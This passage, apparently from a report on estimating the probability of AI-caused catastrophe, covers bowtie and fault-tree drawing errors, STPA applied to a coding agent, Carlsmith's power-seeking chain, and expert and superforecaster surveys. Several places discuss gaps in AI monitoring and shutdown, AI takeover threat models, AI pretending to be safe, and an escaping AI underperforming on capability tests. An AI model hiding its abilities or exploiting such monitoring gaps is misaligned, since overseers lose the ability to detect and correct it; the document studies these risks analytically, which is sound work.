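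"International governance" fails the tests for much the same reason. A treaty does not detect an escaping AI or switch it off. An assessor could replace it with something more specific, such as an international agency that monitors large data centers and can have their power cut within an hour. This would have the parts a barrier needs, but it would be effective only if the agency covered every data center where the AI could run and acted quickly enough. It would not be independent if the agency relied on the same monitoring software as the developer. Auditors could test it with unannounced drills. Most other forms of governance, such as mandatory security inspections of developers, are degradation controls.

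Alignment training is meant to give an AI the goals its developers intend. It is better to include it in the estimate of how likely the threat is, and to reserve the barriers for safeguards that could still work if training had failed. If the threat is "the AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival", successful training prevents the threat from arising, and the threat's presence is evidence that training failed, so the two are not independent. Training is also hard to audit, because an AI with the wrong goals might behave well whenever it suspects a test.

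### Common drawing errors

The most basic mistake is to draw a failed barrier as a threat. Manton and colleagues give the example of a car's brakes, whose failure does nothing while the car is parked in a garage, so the threat must be driving at high speed. The mistake can usually be spotted when a threat is worded as something not working. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, the June 2026 bowtie, lists "off-switch subversion" as a threat, although an off switch is a barrier. This mistake can greatly inflate an estimate. If an AI has a 20% chance of trying to escape and monitoring has a 10% chance of missing the attempt, the probability of an escape is 2%. Drawing "monitoring fails" as a second, independent threat with no barrier raises the estimate to 11.8%.

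Counting one barrier as several makes the estimated risk too low. A diagram might show "behavior monitoring", "anomaly detection" and "incident review" on the same line, each with a 10% probability of failure on demand. All three would fail together 1 time in 1,000 if they were independent, but 1 time in 10 if each consists of the same four people reading the same logs. Analysts can find this repetition by asking who and what each barrier depends on. A barrier can legitimately appear on several threat lines, but the calculation must then account for it failing on all of them at once, which is a simple case of common-cause failure.

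A top event can also contain its own consequence, as in "AI takes over and kills most of humanity". An empty right-hand side is a sign of this, because it is too late for any safeguard to help. Manton and colleagues call the top event the "oh no" moment, when there is still time to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a more suitable starting point, defining loss of control as a state in which an AI has departed so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse unwanted outcomes. Other people might still be able to. In a fault tree, by contrast, the top event may be the final disaster, as in ASI-PATH.

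*Common Bow Tie Errors and How CCPS Concept Book Rectifies* adds human error to the list. People often draw it as a threat, but it is usually a reason a barrier fails.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that fault trees, bowties and standard PRA rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. She thinks careful drawing will not solve this, because the methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, while accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. In her view, the underlying problem is inadequate control.

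Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who or what controls each process, the commands they can give and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could lead to a hazardous state if it is missing, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong situation, stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these problems.

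Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical leading AI company, which they modeled from public documents. They mapped three controllers that influence the company's code: its safety and security team, its software engineers, and the agent itself. One of the eight hazards they identified was that safeguards might not match what the AI could do. From this hazard they derived an unsafe command, in which the safety team orders the agent's shutdown only after the agent has done something harmful. This could happen without anything breaking, because the team might have recognized the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning might have sat in a queue.

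Using a second method, which looks at variation in everyday work, they found a related problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had described monitoring systems that reviewed an agent's work after the session ended, so a warning could arrive after a human reviewer had already accepted the code.

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees and bowties but decided against them. They thought these methods would miss dangerous interactions and assume a clear triggering event, when people might instead lose control gradually.

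Their analysis identifies possible problems in a generic company but doesn't establish that any real company has them. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw the controls differently. They gave no likelihoods, because estimates from public documents would create "a false impression of quantitative grounding". In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) built a framework on Leveson's ideas, but they say it is an open question whether the framework can be applied to superintelligence.

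Bowtie users reply that Leveson's criticism misunderstands the diagram. CCPS and the Energy Institute argue that a bowtie records what has to go right and does not depend on any assumption about how accidents happen, so a team can base one on the results of an STPA. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) proposes a kind of bowtie that can represent interactions.

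This is a good defense of the bowtie as a record of safeguards, but it is less convincing once someone adds probabilities, because the arithmetic needs a definite set of events and a definite relationship between them. The two approaches are still compatible. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA could identify causes that less structured analyses might miss, and recommended it as a complement to existing safety methods. STPA is better at finding problems such as the late shutdown, but it gives no probability of extinction. Analysts can then add the problem to a fault tree as an event such as "the shutdown order takes more than ten minutes", and a company could measure how often that happens by running drills.

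## Multiplying a chain of conditional steps

The simplest structure to quantify is a single path through an event tree. The assessor lists steps that together amount to the catastrophe, estimates the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

The multiplication is correct whether or not the steps are independent, so a wrong answer must come from the numbers people put into it or from routes to catastrophe the chain leaves out. Carlsmith's estimate is useful for studying both problems because a dozen reviewers and a team of forecasters have filled in his chain with their own numbers.

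### Carlsmith's six steps

The chain is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith gave these probabilities for six steps, all by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
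2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
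6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each figure assumes that the steps above it have happened. The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Steps 3 and 5 lower the total most. Carlsmith thought step 3 might be false because training systems against visible power-seeking could help a lot, and companies would have commercial and legal reasons not to release a system they couldn't trust. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, and a developer under pressure from competitors might release it anyway. On step 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than it would take to end human power.

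Carlsmith's total was about 1% when he used low figures for every step and about 40% when he used high ones. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the arguments he had in mind. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without satisfying all six steps.

Carlsmith gave no reason when he raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. One possible reason appears in his replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published with Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He wrote that he had been thinking of revising step 5, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may tend to be those where it can also take over. Doubling his figure for that step to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%.

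Treating the first two steps as certain would have nearly the same effect, giving 9.9%. Step 2 already looks more than 80% likely, since companies are openly trying to build AI agents. It still isn't certain, because an agent that plans well but doesn't understand what power is useful for wouldn't meet Carlsmith's definition.

### Other people's numbers

Twelve invited reviewers gave totals ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Six gave 2% or less.

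Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, gave the same figures as Carlsmith for steps 2, 3 and 4, but his total was only 0.5%. He thought the systems would probably take longer to arrive (25% for step 1). He expected humans to correct most failures, with help from other AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power (20% for step 5). He also thought the AI systems left in charge might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones (50% for step 6). Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave step 3 a probability of 0.1% and step 5 a probability of 0.5%.

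The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They worked alone, then debated one another's views as a team, and made their final updates in May 2023. The table shows their medians beside the figures from Carlsmith and Soares.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
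| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | More than 77% |

The superforecasters gave the first three steps a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% against his 21%. They gave the last three a far lower one, 0.5% against his 25%. The largest part of that difference comes from step 5, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. Step 5 is also where they differ most from Soares, whose figure is nineteen times theirs.

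Soares had two reasons for his 95%. He thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so developers would probably pass through that range of capability quickly. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had wasted the warning about pandemics from COVID-19. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he expected research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought an AI was unlikely to do that much harm and no more.

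Disagreement about step 6 is different because whether a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe depends partly on a person's values. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters about that. Because step 6 is about catastrophe rather than extinction, none of these totals is a probability of extinction. An assessor who wanted one would have to replace step 6 with the probability that everyone dies after humanity loses power.

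Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' total. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record was weaker on long-term questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. The median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians, so this gap doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent. Suppose three people estimate two steps. The first gives 10% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. A survey should therefore multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

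### The multiple-stage fallacy

Two of the reviewers, Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, suspected that the form of the argument had made Carlsmith's answer too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

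Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes for results like this:

- People estimate the later stages as the world looks now, when they should picture a world in which the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought.
- They forget that there may be another way to reach the outcome.
- They are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95%, so each extra stage pushes the product closer to zero.

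Yudkowsky thought that people would make the first mistake even after a warning, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing one. One upset is weak evidence against a method, though, and he accepted that a low initial probability for Trump might have been reasonable. A commenter from an earlier forecasting project recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

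Soares illustrated the third mistake with numbers. If people tend to assign about 50% to each step, a chain of n steps gives a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that this estimate mostly reflected the number of steps.

If so, merging steps should raise the total. Carlsmith had tried this in an appendix, giving the steps of a three-step version 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, slightly less than before. This is a weak test, because he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps and may have chosen figures to match. When Soares tried the same test, he got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so the longer chain lowered his answer by only about a tenth. His total is fifteen times Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement must be about AI and how people would respond to it, not about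 how many steps to use.

The gap is larger for Kokotajlo, whose six figures multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%. He might have set the probabilities of the later steps too low, or he might have been thinking of catastrophes that the chain leaves out.

Carlsmith defended the method by arguing that some outcomes require many things to go a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery next New Year's Day and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities of the steps is the right approach. The conditions still apply when someone gives a single overall estimate, but they are easier to overlook. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument at the right places and making anything that links several steps a step of its own. In Silver's case, that might have meant first asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

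### Chains that end in survival

Soares's deeper complaint was that Carlsmith had multiplied the conditions for catastrophe, when in Soares's view survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He illustrated this with three requirements for humanity to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not offer these figures as his own estimates, but to show that cautious-sounding numbers imply a high risk of catastrophe when they are assigned to the conditions for survival.

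Carlsmith had also tried wording his steps as good news, such as "it won't be possible to build these systems", and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this changed nothing important, because catastrophe still required all six steps to go wrong.

Carlsmith doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's requirements. For example, a research culture of only moderate competence might solve an easy problem. If people were certain to survive with all three requirements in place, and had a 50% chance otherwise, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% plus half of 77.5%, or 61%. The total depends far more on the chance of survival when a requirement fails than on the three probabilities.

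Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, set out a longer list of requirements for survival. His list includes governments not getting in the way of a safe project, researchers noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the leading companies being able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, but he did not get that figure by multiplying. He accepted that meeting one requirement would make meeting the others more likely, because all of them depend on how competently people deal with AI. Adding more requirements therefore could not push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about human competence.

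That is a sound answer to the charge that he had committed the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, but it makes the argument depend mostly on one judgment about competence. The argument also leaves out a step. A reader called titotal objected that the list assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is close to the step on which the superforecasters differed most from Soares.

### How longer lists raise the total

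A chain of requirements for survival is also a list of ways to fail, and people tend to assign too much total probability to long lists. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. In one of the paper's studies, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%. This "unpacking effect" fits the earlier finding about fault-tree branches split in two.

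The effect can be large in a risk assessment. An assessor who lists six independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% probability gets a total of 26%. Splitting every route in two should not change the total, because each half is less likely than the whole route. If the assessor still gives each of the twelve 5%, the total rises to 46%.

A skeptic can lower an estimate by dividing one route to extinction into more steps, and a pessimist can raise it by dividing the danger into more routes. This can happen without dishonesty if they assign middling probabilities to each step or route and don't adjust them for the extra divisions.

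### One set of beliefs, two totals

Suppose an assessor thinks it matters whether researchers find a reliable way to make advanced AI safe and whether developers cooperate to use it. The assessor gives each a 50% chance and expects them to usually go together, because both depend on how seriously people take the problem. The assessor's full beliefs are as follows.

| Do researchers succeed? | Do developers cooperate? | Probability | Chance of catastrophe |
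|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| No | No | 40% | 100% |

The probability of catastrophe is 40% plus half of the 20% in the two middle rows, or 50%. But few people have such a table in mind, and an interviewer who asks for a chain may get a quite different answer.

One interviewer asks about a chain where catastrophe requires researchers to fail and then developers to fail to cooperate. The assessor gives each step 50%, so the chance of catastrophe is 25%. Another interviewer asks the same assessor about a chain where safety requires researchers to succeed and then developers to cooperate. The assessor again gives each step 50%, so the chance of safety is 25% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

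Asking for both chains reveals the problem, because the probabilities of catastrophe and safety should add up to 100%, but the two chains give probabilities that add up to only 50%.

The next check is to ask for the probability of the second step again, this time stating the first step as a condition. In the table, developers fail to cooperate in 40 of the 50 cases where researchers have failed, or 80%. The same correction applies to the chain to safety, so each chain now comes to 40% and the two total 80%.

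The missing 20% is in the middle rows, where one thing goes right and the other goes wrong. These futures count as safe in the chain to catastrophe and as disasters in the chain to safety. An interviewer can find them by asking how a step in each chain could fail without producing the opposite outcome. Once the assessor splits them evenly between catastrophe and safety, both methods give 50%.

Assessors can also compare the product with a direct estimate of the total. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether the two differed and in which direction. Another check is to compare answers to related questions. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first step would be feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans across most kinds of mental work) by the same date. Both figures could be right because the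 definitions differ, but Carlsmith was not sure that they differed enough to explain the gap.

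## Where the input probabilities come from

Every event in a fault tree or bowtie needs a probability. Without enough past failures to count, an assessor of AI risk has to ask people for their judgment, look for similar events in the past, or test current AI systems and decide what the results imply. Most assessors have asked people. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources on existential hazards and found that all those discussing AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

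### Surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Most answered one question about extinction, assigned at random from a set of three.

| Event | Median | Mean | Answers |
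|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. An assessor who treats every respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean. The median doesn't depend on how high the highest estimates are, so in the first row it would still be 5% if everyone who answered 50% had answered 99%.

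All of these figures include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The median in the second row is twice that in the first, although it should be no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was inconsistent, but the result fits the unpacking effect, in which naming a particular cause makes an outcome seem more likely.

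Wording made a bigger difference elsewhere in the survey. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They acknowledge that if small changes in wording can change answers this much, even the average answer may be a poor guide.

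Only 15% of the people the survey's organizers contacted took part. The organizers kept the invitation vague, offered $50 to raise the response rate, and found no sign that the low rate had distorted the results much. It is also unclear whether AI researchers are the right people to ask. They know the technology, but they have no special skill in forecasting, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

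A small survey from March 2026 shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. The audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered a version of the first question in the table. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band before the event, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organizers had also changed the wording to ask about "unimpeded" AI development. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median after the event was 70%.

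The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves, with new questions each time. In May and June 2026, its organizers asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts under slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

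| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An assessor cannot use these figures directly in an estimate of extinction risk, because a disaster that kills 10% of people leaves more than seven billion alive. The figures are also conditional on particular scenarios, so calculating an overall probability requires knowing how likely each scenario is.

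For an earlier LEAP result, the organizers asked the experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled each scenario. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which is a predicted share of the panel rather than a probability of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute first reported the figure as a probability and, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, corrected its report after readers objected.

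### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them, read each other's reasons and could then revise. People usually answer surveys quickly and alone. The tournament's 59 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting this, so the organizers paid participants for arguments that persuaded others, for accurate forecasts of nearer events, and for guessing what other participants would say.

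| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts in the first row are those who specialized in AI. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

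Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the superforecasters' low figure. When the organizers later asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the figure the experts gave without that assumption.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. He also thought that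 59 questions were too many for anyone to examine the disagreement about AI thoroughly.

Forecasts also vary widely within the groups, which the medians don't show. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 7 of 163 forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Taken literally, that means no evidence could change their minds, because under Bayes' theorem a prior of zero stays at zero. They probably meant that the risk was negligible, but an assessor would have to replace the zeros with a small positive number before using a method that multiplies estimates together.

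### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and AI as the only subject. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31.

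At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the skeptics. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused even these small changes.

The organizers tested several explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was unlikely to be the cause, since each group could summarize the other's case well. The groups also didn't differ much about when powerful AI would arrive. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

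Differing expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organizers calculated that resolving a leading crux like this one would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

Most of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would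 cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that period.

These views came from different starting points. Skeptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from what had happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

An assessor who wants one number from these two groups has to choose how to combine them. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. If the skeptics had said 0.0012% instead, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, because it stays close to half the concerned group's figure however small the skeptics' figure gets, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.15%. Neither average represents what anyone in the study came to believe through the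 discussion.

### Percentages and odds

People's estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. In a follow-up, researchers gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues note that estimates of the risk from AI also differed by nearly six orders of magnitude.

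The researchers changed both the examples and the answer format, so the cause is uncertain. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be. The format may also have mattered, because people use percentages for things like elections and odds for things like lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write "1%" in one format and "1 in a million" in the other without noticing that the second is 10,000 times smaller. Readers discussing the tournament's announcement suggested separating the two explanations by giving some people tiny percentages as examples and others everyday odds, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails.

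The tournament's participants may be less susceptible. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that most of the experts had already formed considered views and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker in superforecasters and still change their estimates enormously.

The experiment doesn't show which format gives better answers, since examples of rare events could make people's estimates too low and percentages could make them too high. An assessor can still ask for estimates in both formats and follow up on any large difference. The problem is probably smaller for events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely, which is one reason to ask about the separate steps toward extinction as well as extinction itself.

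### Reference classes

Another approach starts with how often something happened in similar cases, known as a reference class, and adjusts for how the new case differs. Good forecasters often work this way. Superhuman AI has no close precedent, so Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathered several loose ones and calculated what each implies about the chance of human extinction over 50 years.

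| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that face a newly arrived, more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Near 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Incidents involving current AI systems | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

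His estimate of the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. Comparing AI to an asteroid, as another thing people say could end humanity, puts the estimate near the bottom of that range, while comparing it to the arrival of humans among other animals puts it near the top.

The same evidence can lead to very different probabilities, depending on the reference class. About half of all large animal species died out after humans spread around the world, which suggests a probability of 50%. If the reference class is instead the arrival of any great ape, Freitas-Groff divides by eight, because there are eight great ape species and only humans caused extinctions on this scale, and gets 6.25%. If it is the arrival of any primate, he divides by about 450 and gets 0.11%.

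No past invention has caused human extinction, so the simple frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff avoids an estimate of zero by starting from a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which treats every frequency as possible. After n inventions without an extinction, the probability that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (n + 1). Counting 7 threatening inventions in history gives 6.3%, and counting 80 gives 0.6%. The result depends mostly on what counts as one threatening invention, and Freitas-Groff says his choice was subjective.

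The result also depends on the averaging method. Across all his classes, the weighted arithmetic mean is about 4% and the weighted geometric mean is about 0.03%.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with a new comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He offers the figures as starting points that people should adjust. His 50-year figures count from the arrival of superhuman AI, so an estimate for a fixed date such as 2070 also has to include the chance that such AI arrives in time.

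In the same exercise, he estimated that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans, far above his figures for extinction. People who rely on these comparisons should therefore expect AI to take over a large share of human resources, but not necessarily to kill everyone.

### Tests of AI systems

Developers and outside evaluators run thousands of tests on AI systems, but a test score is not a probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues summarize a six-step method, published by Murray and colleagues in 2025, for using scores to estimate that probability. Analysts first choose representative scenarios, such as a certain type of criminal attacking a certain type of company. They break each scenario down into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They then use historical data to set a baseline without AI. Next they choose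 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that are relevant to particular steps of the attack. Experts use an AI system's scores on these benchmarks to estimate how much each number would change if attackers had that system. Finally, the analysts combine the numbers.

In an invented example, criminals attempt 100 attacks a year. They get into the network half the time, take control of it in 40% of those cases, and avoid detection in 20% of the cases where they take control. The probability of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%, so there are four successful attacks a year. If each costs $1 million, the annual damage is $4 million. A new AI system then solves 60% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark. The experts conclude that it would raise the probability of taking control from 40% to 60% and, by making attacks easier, raise the number of attempts to 150. There would then be nine successful attacks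 a year, and the AI would have added $5 million to the annual damage.

The experts are uncertain about each probability, so the analysts fit a curve called a Beta distribution to the experts' estimates. The curve shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each curve and calculates the result, which gives a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

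The weak point is how experts convert a benchmark score into a probability. Benchmarks test whether a system has an ability, but they don't measure how often people would use it successfully against defenders who adapt. Developers can also tune a system to do well on benchmarks. Few experts know both AI and the relevant field well.

Murray and colleagues therefore also tried simulated experts, which are language models that analysts prompt to answer as specialists would. These are cheap, and in some studies their estimates correlate closely with human ones. But correlation does not show that the estimates are accurate, since a simulated expert that always gave ten times the human figure would correlate perfectly. Other researchers have found that such estimates vary from model to model and favor situations that are common in the training data. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are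 is also circular, especially if the concern is that they might mislead people.

Researchers have applied the method mainly to misuse. A companion paper used it for cyberattacks, where analysts have MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' techniques, as well as incident reports and hacking benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no equivalent catalog and no historical cases to show which scenarios an analyst should include.

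The method also needs a baseline rate to adjust, because it measures how much AI adds to something people already do, such as criminals attacking companies. Loss of control of an advanced AI has no earlier rate, because it could not happen before such systems existed. Test scores are also harder to interpret, since an AI trying to escape would have a reason to do badly on a test of its ability to do so. For an assessment of extinction, benchmarks are more useful for individual steps, such as whether a system can copy itself to another computer, than for the whole sequence.

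### Getting better estimates from experts

If experts must supply many of the numbers, an analyst can try to find out whose judgment to trust. In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, the experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows or can easily find out, and those who do better get more weight.

Suppose two experts put the chance of some event at 2% and 20%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 11%. The analyst also asks each expert about 20 quantities whose true values the analyst knows. For each quantity, the expert gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The first expert's ranges contain it 18 times out of 20, which matches the stated 90%, and the second's only 9 times. If the analyst therefore gives the experts weights of 80% and 20%, the combined estimate falls to 5.6%.

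Beard and colleagues report that Cooke's method has beaten simple averaging in several studies, but they consider it a poor fit for existential risk. The test questions should resemble the real one, and there are no past human extinctions to base them on. An analyst could instead test experts on forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two, but nobody knows whether people who do well on those also make good forecasts for the end of the century. The tournament's organizers included questions about 2024 and 2030 partly to find out.

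Analysts can also weight experts by how their peers rate them, but these ratings may only measure reputation. Another method is to ask the same question twice, years apart, and give more weight to experts whose answers are consistent, but an expert who changed an estimate may have learned something.

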